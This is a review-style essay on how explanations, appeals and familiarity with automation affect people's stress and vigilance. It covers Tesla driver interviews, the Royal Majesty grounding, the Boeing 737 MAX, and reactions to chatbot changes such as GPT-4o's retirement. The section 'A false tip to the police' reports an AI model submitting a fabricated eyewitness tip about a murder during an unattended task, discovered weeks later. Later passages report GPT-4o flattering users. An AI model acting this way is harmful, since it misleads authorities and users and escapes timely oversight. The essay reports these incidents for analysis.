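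None of the studies above compared the stress of people who received an explanation, a right to appeal, both or neither, so it is unknown whether an explanation lowers stress when people can do nothing about the decision. The experiments by Binns, Lee, Ochmann and their colleagues, by Henning and Langenbach, and by Strobel did not measure stress or anxiety. The study of university topics came closest because it measured satisfaction and outrage, but the students received no real explanation.

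Appraisal theory suggests that an explanation's effect on stress depends on the reason it gives. A mother who learns that every daycare centre was full may be relieved that she did nothing wrong, even if she cannot appeal. A driver who learns that her age counted against her may feel worse because she cannot change it. An appeal could also add to stress, since it takes effort and delays the final decision. Fairness ratings cannot show whether explanations or appeals reduce stress, because someone may accept that a refusal was fair and still lose sleep over the lost income.

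The right to appeal matters for accuracy as well as feelings. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 40 of those 100 appeal successfully. If half of those 40 decide not to appeal because they receive a reassuring but vague letter, 80 wrong refusals will stand instead of 60. A letter listing the facts behind each refusal could lead to more successful appeals, since people would recognise a wrong address or someone else's debt. None of the fairness experiments tested whether explanations helped people identify wrong decisions.

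European Union law mostly links explanations to a way to challenge the decision. Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that are fully automated. Where the law permits such decisions, people can usually also ask for human intervention and contest the result. Since February 2024, the Digital Services Act has required online platforms to give reasons when they remove posts, and all but the smallest must offer a way to complain. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt a directive that lets platform workers ask for an explanation and a review of decisions such as account suspensions. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions. This right was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing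 the main rules for high-risk systems, to which the right is tied.

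## Interviews and accident reports from people who supervise automation

Drivers, pilots and ships' officers may supervise the same automation for years, while most experiments last less than a day, so their accounts can show how people behave once a system has become familiar. In interviews, Tesla drivers said they relaxed and watched the automation less when they found it reliable, but stayed tense and alert when it often made mistakes. Accident investigations describe some supervisors who did not notice a problem for hours, and others who noticed one immediately but did not know what it was.

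### Two systems in the same car

For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023), Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla drivers between February and June 2022. All of them had Autopilot, which keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front, mainly on motorways. About 84 also had Full Self-Driving Beta, an unfinished system that could turn, change lanes and drive through cities. Both systems required constant supervision. On average, the drivers had used Autopilot for 27 months and the Beta for eight.

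The table shows how many drivers mentioned each change. A dash means that the paper gives no count.

| Change the drivers described | Autopilot | Full Self-Driving Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Less workload | 73 | – |
| More workload | – | 25 |
| Less stress | 33 | – |
| More stress | – | 19 |
| Over-reliance | 22 | – |
| Taking their eyes off the road | 46 | – |
| Driving without hands on the wheel | 21 | 2 |
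| Letting their mind wander or nodding off | 15 | – |

One driver went 44 miles on Autopilot without looking up. Another looked up from a conversation too late to avoid a block of Styrofoam that the car had not detected. Some drivers hung weights on the steering wheel so that the car would register a hand there. With Full Self-Driving Beta, by contrast, one driver had to take over 43 times on an 11-mile round trip to work, and others compared using it to babysitting. One driver estimated their attention at 80% of normal with Autopilot and 200% with the Beta.

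These accounts fit the attention model, including its prediction that noticing a failure restores attention. One driver admitted to trusting Autopilot too much at first and feeling like a passenger, until the car hit some debris and frightened them.

Drivers had also learned what kinds of error to expect. Several kept a foot over the accelerator because they thought the car was more likely to brake for no reason than to fail to brake. One sometimes sat cross-legged on empty roads at night, reasoning that the car would almost never brake by itself without shadows or oncoming traffic. But the car could still make other errors in the dark, such as missing an object in the road, and a driver sitting cross-legged would take longer to reach the brake.

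Nordhoff and colleagues' comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the systems' reliability. Drivers used Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have no junctions or pedestrians, and the Beta mostly on city streets, which demand more attention in any car. They also had much less time to get used to the Beta. Before they could use it, Tesla emailed them a warning that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Some interviewees used almost the same words, so the warning may have shaped their behaviour, or at least how they described it.

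Most of the drivers were enthusiasts. The researchers recruited them through Tesla forums and social media. Of the drivers, 91% were men and 30% were engineers. Tesla had also chosen who could use the Beta, partly by how safely they drove. Such people might exaggerate how relaxing Autopilot is, but they had little reason to invent stories about falling asleep, so their reports of problems like this are more convincing than their praise.

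Another weakness of the interviews is that they rely on memory. Forty-seven drivers said Autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings, and about as many described taking their eyes off the road. Both could be true of the same person at different times, but drivers cannot remember hazards they never saw. Some drivers also used the systems' names imprecisely. One who had nodded off on long highway drives blamed "FSD", although the paper lists the remark under Autopilot.

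The numbers in the table are not estimates of how common each experience is. The interviewer asked directly about drivers' eyes, hands and feet, but stress came up only when drivers described their experience in general, so some may have felt it without mentioning it. One researcher sorted all the remarks, and nobody checked whether a second person would have sorted them the same way.

In 2024, Tesla renamed the city system Full Self-Driving (Supervised) after rebuilding much of its software. If drivers need to correct the newer versions less often, the attention model predicts that they will feel less stress and spend more time looking away, like the Autopilot users of 2022. Interviewing the same drivers before and after a major update would test this better than comparing two systems on different roads.

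### Automation surprise and mode confusion

Pilots had similar problems decades earlier. In the late 1980s, the psychologist Earl Wiener reported that pilots of highly automated airliners kept asking three questions about the automation: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Pilots often didn't know even what it was doing, which is more basic than having an explanation or being able to predict its next action.

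In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied pilots' problems with cockpit automation through pilots' reports, observations of training and an experiment in which 20 airline pilots flew a simulator. The pilots managed well in routine conditions, but unusual events exposed gaps in many pilots' knowledge of the automation. Sarter and Woods used the term "automation surprise" for cases where automation does something its users did not expect, or fails to do something they did.

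A common cause is mode confusion, where the user believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another. A mode is a setting that determines how the system behaves and what the user's commands mean. In an early Airbus A320, for example, entering "33" to begin a descent meant an angle of 3.3 degrees in one mode, or about 800 feet per minute at a typical approach speed. In another mode, it meant 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast. French investigators thought this kind of mix-up was a likely cause of a 1992 crash near Strasbourg that killed 87 people.

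Consistency does not prevent mode confusion. The A320 followed the same rules every time, but a pilot could predict its descent only by knowing which mode it was in. The risk grows when automation changes mode without a command, because the user has done nothing that would remind them of the change.

Mode confusion is more dangerous when nothing surprising happens, because an automation surprise, though it can be frightening, lets the user notice that something is wrong.

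### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. At 10:25 pm on 10 June, it ran aground near Nantucket Island with 1,509 people on board, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million in repairs and lost revenue.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traced the error to a loose cable. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable between the ship's GPS receiver and its antenna came apart. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. Dead reckoning does not allow for wind or current, which pushed the ship 17 miles west in about 33.5 hours, or only about half a mile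 per hour.

The receiver signalled the change with a one-second chirp and then displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant that it had no valid satellite position. The officers knew what both codes meant but did not notice them. The letters were small, and the receiver was in a chart room behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. The installers had not connected the louder external alarm that the receiver could have triggered.

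The autopilot gave no sign of trouble either. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the designers had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark, so the map on the console kept showing the ship on course.

Another alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own estimate. But once the GPS receiver had switched to dead reckoning, it and the autopilot were both calculating position from the same speed and heading data. The two positions contained the same error, so they matched and the alarm did not sound.

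The crew's manual checks had a similar flaw. The captain required officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the position from the GPS. An independent radio system called Loran-C was working throughout. Near Bermuda, the two systems' positions normally differed by up to a mile, so the drift should have become noticeable after a few hours. One officer recalled comparing them at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and finding them about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, the real difference by then was about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

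As the ship approached land, the officers interpreted what they saw to match the map. One expected to pass a buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, and a buoy appeared on the radar at the expected time and place. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. The officer could not identify it by eye because of glare on the water, but doing so seemed unnecessary given the map.

The officer who took over at 8 p.m. never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that the GPS showed the ship on course and that the radar might have failed to pick up the buoy. Lookouts reported red lights that were not normally visible from the shipping lanes, and then blue and white water ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. Setting the radar to a range of 12 miles instead of six would have shown him Nantucket.

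The officers showed automation bias when they trusted the map despite such evidence, but their failure to notice the "DR" display for more than a day looks more like complacency. The ship's GPS had been reliable for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought the officers may have concluded from this that they no longer needed a second source.

The receiver's message was also an accurate explanation, in words the crew understood. It did not help because it was brief, small and in another room. Someone who studies only whether an explanation is accurate and clear would miss these problems.

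### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots could tell immediately that something was wrong, but nobody had told them about the software responsible.

The software, known as MCAS, lowered the aircraft's nose when it seemed to be pointing too high. Boeing had added it so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s despite its larger engines. The system relied on a single sensor, according to the Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019). On this aircraft the sensor was miscalibrated, so MCAS pushed the nose down when there was no need. Each time the pilots used the switches on their control columns to raise the nose, MCAS paused for about five seconds, then started again. The captain countered MCAS more than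 20 times.

Indonesian investigators found that the flight manual and pilot training "did not include information about MCAS", according to The Phnom Penh Post. Other warnings made the problem harder to diagnose. The captain's control column shook to signal that the aircraft was about to stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) examines the assumptions behind the approval of MCAS, including how soon pilots would recognise a failure and how much it would add to their workload. The manufacturer had assumed that pilots would cope, but a pilot can take much longer to respond to a failure amid several other warnings than to the same failure alone.

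It is unclear whether an explanation would have saved the flight. The evening before, the same aircraft had behaved in the same way on its way to Jakarta. That crew did not know about MCAS either, but they cut the power to the motor it used and completed the flight by hand. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped them. Their written report did not mention the shaking column or how they had solved the problem, so the next crew lacked that information as well.

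An explanation may tell people what to do, but they may still be unable to do it in time. After the crash, Boeing reminded pilots how to cut the power and told airlines about MCAS. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. According to the preliminary investigation, its pilots cut the power but could not then adjust the aircraft by hand at such high speed. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

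The Lion Air report lists nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*), including faults in design, maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. A description of MCAS might have helped the pilots find the right procedure sooner, but the investigation cannot show that it would have been enough to prevent the crash.

### A false tip to the police

Software can also act wrongly when nobody is watching it closely. On 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its developer, Anthropic, had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched "the description" near the scene, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

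Anthropic found the message on 28 September, 72 days after the error, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The spam filter limited the harm, but the model's supervisors learned of the error too late to prevent any.

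The instructions told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. An explanation from the model at the time might have revealed the problem, but only to someone who read it. A company that runs thousands of such tasks cannot have a person read every step, so detection depends on which records it checks and how soon. In another case of late detection, a review Anthropic began on 23 July 2026 found incidents in cybersecurity tests dating back to April.

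### What accident reports can and cannot show

A single investigation can establish that a particular chain of events is possible. The 1995 Royal Majesty accident showed that a crew could miss a change of mode for 33 hours in good weather, which a designer might previously have assumed would never happen.

One case cannot show how often such failures happen. Investigators study groundings, not the voyages on which officers skip the same check and arrive safely. If officers failed to cross-check their position in 18 of 20 groundings, but also on 90% of safe voyages, the figures would give no evidence that the omission makes a grounding more likely.

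Collections of incidents are broader but have the same limitation. The NTSB cites a study of 100 marine accidents in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35, and poor equipment design to about a third. These figures do not measure how much safer a well-trained crew with well-designed equipment would be.

Pilots' reports of their own mistakes include many events that did not end in a crash. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 such incidents from 1986 to 1992. The main problem was a failure to monitor, most often because another task distracted the pilot. Over-reliance on automation was a separate category. But pilots choose which incidents to report, and they may find it easier to admit being busy than trusting the automation too much.

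Investigators also know the outcome, which makes warnings look clearer than they were and can make almost any missing explanation look decisive. They can see that the red lights off Nantucket were a vital clue, but the officer on watch had to pick that clue out from everything else he saw and heard that evening.

Accident reports are even weaker evidence about stress. Investigators can reconstruct what a crew did from instruments and recordings, but they rarely have measurements of how the crew felt. The Royal Majesty's officers had good reason to feel calm and Lion Air's pilots had good reason to be afraid, but we can't tell from either report how much those feelings affected the crew's performance and how much was due to what they knew.

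### Whether complacency explains accidents

The NTSB listed the officers' over-reliance on automation first among the probable causes of the grounding. It also cited poor training, faults in the design of the bridge system, and the last officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. Researchers disagree about whether terms such as "over-reliance" and "complacency" explain an accident or only blame the people involved.

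Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that complacency is a "folk model", an everyday label that sounds like a scientific explanation but replaces one vague term with another instead of identifying a mechanism. The reasoning can also become circular, which makes the explanation impossible to disprove. Investigators may infer that a crew was complacent because it missed a failure, and then say that it missed the failure because it was complacent.

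The wording of some definitions supports their concern. According to Gawron, the system through which US pilots report their mistakes defines complacency as a form of "self-satisfaction". That is a judgement about character, which an investigator cannot make from a ship's instruments.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens responded to this kind of criticism in 2008, arguing that trust in automation and related concepts are measurable and well supported by experiments. Researchers can avoid circular reasoning by measuring how often people check a system before it fails, or by changing its reliability and seeing whether people's detection of failures changes, as the 1993 flight-simulation experiment did. If people checked reliable automation just as often as unreliable automation, the theory would be wrong.

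Evidence that some people are complacent by nature is much weaker. In a 2001 experiment that Gawron describes, Prinzel and colleagues had 40 students monitor an automated system while doing two other tasks. Students who scored high on a complacency questionnaire monitored it worse, the opposite of what Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman had found. The complacency scores also correlated at 0.71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs, so they may partly reflect absent-mindedness.

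A rough calculation suggests that the officers of the Royal Majesty checked the GPS less often than its risk of failure warranted. They already went to the chart room every hour to plot the ship's position. Suppose comparing the GPS with Loran-C took an extra minute, worth about $1. With $7 million at stake, the check was worthwhile if it had more than one chance in seven million of preventing a grounding. Suppose also that the GPS failed silently only once in three and a half years, or about 30,000 hours, and that only one such failure in 100 led to a grounding. Each hourly check would still have about one chance in three million of preventing a grounding, which is more than enough to justify it.

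This calculation avoids the circular reasoning because it does not depend on the officers' character or on knowing that the ship ran aground. But it does not explain why they neglected the check. The NTSB cited the 1993 experiment as evidence that people monitor automation poorly, yet people in that experiment caught nearly all the failures when they had nothing else to do. The ship's officers had fewer competing tasks, but the GPS failure was harder to notice because the console looked the same whether the GPS was working or not.

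How people explain an accident affects what they do next. The cruise line let the last officer go, but any replacement would have had the same one-second alarm and the same misleading map. The NTSB recommended alarms that sound until someone turns them off, and systems that compare positions from independent receivers and alert the crew when they differ. It also told the company to make its officers check their position against landmarks, depth readings and more than one instrument. The automatic comparison would help even a complacent crew, and the manual checks would still work if the new alarm failed.

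## What users report when a chatbot's behaviour changes

A chatbot can change overnight because it runs on its developer's computers, and the developer can alter or replace the model behind it at any time. A large change breaks many users' expectations at once, so researchers can treat it as a natural experiment and compare what people wrote before and after it.

Users have described some changes in a chatbot's behaviour as like losing a colleague or a friend. Their accounts are good evidence that a change can cause distress, but they don't reliably show how many people feel it or which part of the change caused it. Tests suggest that the models' behaviour did change, though perhaps not in the way users thought.

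### Replika's companions in 2023

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of the AI companion app Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka then removed erotic role play, a subscription feature, for users worldwide without telling them. Companions that had previously taken part now replied "let's change the subject". Users reportedly did not know why this had happened or how long it would last. In the experiments on chatbot refusals, people found brief, unexplained refusals like this the most frustrating.

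In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) used software to label the mood of 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 per day before the change to 141 per day after it, and positive posts rose from 24 to 60. People were posting more overall, so the share of negative posts is a better measure, and it rose by 11 percentage points. That share fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022 and by four points after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the time of year nor the mere fact of an update explains the reaction.

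De Freitas and colleagues suggest that a companion's stable character makes users feel they know who it is and can predict its reactions, so a sudden change feels like losing the companion. When asked to imagine various losses, 120 users expected to mourn their Replika (rated 64 out of 100) more than a favourite app or brand, but less than a pet (75). These users came from Replika's official online communities, and about half regarded their Replika as a partner. Many of the people who posted in February 2023 had also lost a feature they had paid for, so we cannot use their posts to separate grief over the changed character from anger about the missing feature.

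### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024, was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, gives the sequence of changes that followed:

- **April 2025:** OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then reversed the update because the model had become too flattering and agreeable.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. It brought GPT-4o back as an option within days, after protests.
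- **September 2025:** OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had chosen.
- **January and February 2026:** OpenAI announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February.

Even while GPT-4o was available, then, choosing it did not guarantee that it would write every answer.

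### What users said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts on X that used the protest hashtag #keep4o, made by 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. More than half fitted none of the study's ten categories.

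People who used GPT-4o for work had learned its quirks and built their routines around its answers. One called it a partner in their creative business and described losing it without notice as a huge blow. Even a better model can make such knowledge useless, as can an update that changes where an AI makes errors. Paying customers also objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice of model, and others wrote that they were grieving for a friend they hadn't been able to say goodbye to.

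Lai then tested whether posts about losing choice were more likely to demand rights, such as a say in decisions. Of the posts that called the change "forced" or used similarly strong words, 52% demanded rights, compared with 15% of posts that mentioned lost choice only indirectly or not at all. Strong words about choice had no such link with expressions of grief. However, only 31 posts used these words, and calling a change "forced" is already close to claiming a right to refuse it, so the result may reflect how people argue more than what upset them.

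Wu studied a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, collecting 61,846 posts in 38 languages and using an AI model to sort them by content. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a relationship with it, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count under two reasons. Only 2% of the posts clear enough to sort were mainly about finding an alternative.

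Reactions also differed by language. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, examined 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025 and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts but 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. It could also come from differences in who uses X in each language, or from the jokes and memes that made many English posts hard to classify. Lai found attachment in 27% of English posts from the same month, so these percentages depend heavily on the sample and the definition of attachment.

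Some users had romantic relationships with chatbots. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members. About 17% of the posts were about model updates and loss. Of these, 27% described a sudden break or bereavement, and 22% described a companion's personality drifting even though its model supposedly had not changed. Members tried to protect their companions by saving conversations or writing a description of the companion's voice to give to the next model.

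In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) used interviews, four weeks of diaries and focus groups to study 18 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. One man had spent months building a romantic companion. He said OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o had "lobotomized" her, and that moving her to another service produced only a poor copy.

Vecchione and colleagues argue that companies change such systems without notifying users or getting their consent, but this man is the only participant they quote about an update. Several others disliked how readily their chatbot agreed with them, and many had written instructions telling it not to flatter them. They might have welcomed the less agreeable model that upset him.

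### Who posts, and how other releases compare

People who post about a change are rarely typical of those it affects. The posts in Wu's study came from 6,270 accounts. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), so that is fewer than one account for every 100,000 users. Many unhappy people never post, but we can't tell how many from the posts alone. If an update pleased 90% of users and upset 10%, and the upset users were 20 times as likely to post, about 69% of the posts would be negative.

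Most of the #keep4o studies also lack a baseline, because nobody used the hashtag before the change. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) avoids this problem by using 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums, collected between October 2022 and December 2025. The researchers used an AI model to label the mood of posts about particular models, then compared equal periods before and after each release.

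| Release | Change in share of positive posts (points) | Change in share of negative posts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

Users welcomed Anthropic's Claude 4 largely because the programming tool Claude Code became widely available with it. After GPT-5, complaints about removed features, forced upgrades and worse performance all increased. Many subsided after the GPT-5.1 update, though users did not become enthusiastic.

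Even this comparison has a weakness, because the people who post can change too. In the study, posts about DeepSeek's models rose from 119 to 2,253 when R1 came out. Many newcomers were angry because the service was overloaded, so the figures do not show that existing users changed their minds.

GPT-4o had disappointed many people when it first appeared. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the share of posts about unmet expectations rose by 19 points after its release, the largest rise of any theme in the study. OpenAI had demonstrated live voice and video features that most users could not yet try. A company can therefore disappoint users without removing anything, if its publicity leads them to expect something it does not deliver.

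### Perceived and measured change

Many protesters said that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations written by a clinical psychologist. The scripts covered problems such as panic attacks, loneliness and self-harm. Each of three OpenAI models went through every script five times, giving 2,100 replies. An automated judge scored the replies from one to ten on several qualities, including these three:

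| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but more likely to give advice that they should have left to a professional. In one script, a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

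Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remember a conversation's best moments, and that GPT-4o produced more of these because its answers varied more. If so, a more consistent model could seem colder without being less empathetic on average. The evidence for this explanation is weak. GPT-4o's empathy scores had a standard deviation of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for GPT-5-mini, and part of that spread comes from differences between the scripts. o4-mini's scores varied even more (0.81), yet it had no comparable following, which Keeman and Keeman attribute to how few ordinary users had talked to it.

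There are also reasons to doubt that empathy stayed the same. GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, which might have scored differently. The judge was a product of the first author's company, and the researchers had not checked its scores against human experts' scores. All three models had a median of nine out of ten for empathy, which leaves little room for a difference to show. No users rated the replies, so a model could score well and still sound unfamiliar or cold to someone used to GPT-4o.

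Kirgis and colleagues found a large change in how the models treat users. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI played a user drawn to conspiracies, delusions or pseudoscience. Research assistants graded the replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery, raising the emotional tone or treating a delusion as true. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o showed three times as much of this behaviour as GPT-5. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of flattery or excessive agreement per reply.

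Users who found GPT-5 less affirming may therefore have noticed a real difference, even if they were wrong to call it a loss of empathy. Some of what they missed may also have been bad for them. A chatbot that agrees with a person's false belief may make them feel understood and more certain of it. Replacing that chatbot could cause distress and lower trust while reducing over-reliance.

The same experiment raises another doubt about the empathy scores. Keeman and Keeman reached the models through OpenAI's programming interface, which software developers use, instead of through the website. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved very differently in the two places, suggesting outside help 40 times as often on the website.

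A model can also change while its name stays the same. When researchers tested GPT-5 through the programming interface in August 2025, it showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. People who use companion chatbots may sometimes be right when they say that a supposedly unchanged model has changed. But a chatbot's answers vary by chance, and users can rarely tell whether an odd reply comes from an update.

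### Possible causes of the distress

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, it changed the chatbot's style, gave users almost no notice and took away their choice of model, all at once. The studies can only partly separate the effects of these three factors.

| Possible cause | Relevant evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The change itself | Reddit users welcomed Claude 4, and Replika's June 2023 update did not raise the share of negative posts | Change alone does not always upset people who post |
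| Lack of notice | #keep4o posting peaked in February 2026, although OpenAI had given two weeks' notice | Two weeks' notice did not prevent protest, but longer notice might help |
| Lack of a reason | Replika users reportedly did not know why their companions had changed | Very little, because no study compared explained and unexplained changes |
| Loss of choice | Strong words about lost choice went with demands for rights, but not with grief | Lost choice and grief are partly separate complaints, but the link does not show what caused either |
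| Dislike of the new style | 31% of posts with a reason cited GPT-4o's style or answers, and tests found that GPT-5 flattered users less | Users had a real difference to react to, but they lost the old model at the same time |

The two removals of GPT-4o are a poor test of the effect of advance notice because they differed in other ways. The second was final, and by then users had an organised campaign. Notice could even increase the number of posts by giving people time to protest before the decision takes effect, so a rise in posts would not mean that notice had made them more distressed.

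A developer could separate the causes by giving randomly chosen users earlier notice, a fuller reason or longer access to the old model. It would need to survey users, including those who do not post, and measure their stress before and after the change. A month's notice will only postpone users' disappointment if they mainly dislike the new style. If they mainly resent losing control, a choice of models may help even those who end up preferring the new one.

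### Notice and access to older models

Developers already promise notice before they retire some models. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source software built on AI models, OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models and lists the earliest dates it might retire its current ones. OpenAI's longer notice periods evidently did not apply to people who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

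AI companies can also keep an older model available, as OpenAI did in August 2025. OpenAI also offers software developers dated versions of its models that stay fixed. As of August 2026, the most recent dated version of GPT-4o was from November 2024, so it lacked the later changes that ChatGPT users had grown used to. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) of its retired models. It could therefore bring a retired model back, but preserving the weights does not by itself let anyone use the model.

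Keeping GPT-4o available spares some users grief, but it puts others at greater risk if the model is worse at detecting when a teenager is in danger. The users who most want to keep a model may also be the most exposed to its faults, because they confide in it most.

There is little evidence on whether any of these measures reduces distress. *When the Model Retires* examines how the length of notice relates to software developers' move to a new model, but does not measure how ordinary users feel. Naito recommends keeping both models available for a short period, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend keeping established models during a transition, but neither tested the idea.

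The closest thing to a test came in March 2023, when Luka let people who had joined Replika before February 2023 return to their original companions. De Freitas and colleagues' Reddit data end in February, before the option existed. They also designed an experiment around the option and predicted that it would make people less likely to feel they had lost their companion. Even if they are right, users might feel better because they have a choice or simply because they get back the companion they prefer.

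### Published rules and judgment

Some developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. In principle, a user could read these to predict what a model will do in a situation they have not tried.

Fixed rules make a chatbot's behaviour easier to predict. Suppose a chatbot always tells people who ask about stopping a medicine to speak to their doctor. Anyone who knows the rule can foresee the answer and notice if the chatbot breaks it. But the rule works badly for someone who already has a schedule from their doctor for reducing the dose and only wants help setting reminders. A chatbot that uses judgment could help this person, but other users would find it harder to predict when it will refer them to a doctor instead.

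Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes a trade-off between rules and judgment. Rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for users to persuade a model to break, but they cannot cover every case. Anthropic therefore relies mainly on values and judgment, with a few absolute limits, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganised its guidance around five values, including honesty and care. It argued that more capable models need judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. OpenAI kept firm boundaries but dropped much of its detailed guidance on style.

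Style was one of the main reasons people gave for wanting GPT-4o back. Because there is less written guidance on style, users may find it harder to predict how the next model will talk to them, even if they can predict what it will refuse to do. Explaining the values behind a model's behaviour could partly make up for this. For example, a user who knows why a model is cautious about medicines may be able to guess how it will handle a new case.

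A published document describes how a developer intends its model to behave, which may differ from how the model does behave. OpenAI's Model Spec already warned against flattering users when the company released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that flattered them. The document could not have helped users predict that update, but it gave them a standard to cite when criticising it.

None of the studies of chatbot changes tested whether people who read these documents predict a model's behaviour better or feel less upset when it changes. Researchers could test prediction by showing the document to half of a group of users, then asking everyone to predict the model's replies to unfamiliar requests. They would also need to check how many users read such a document outside an experiment.
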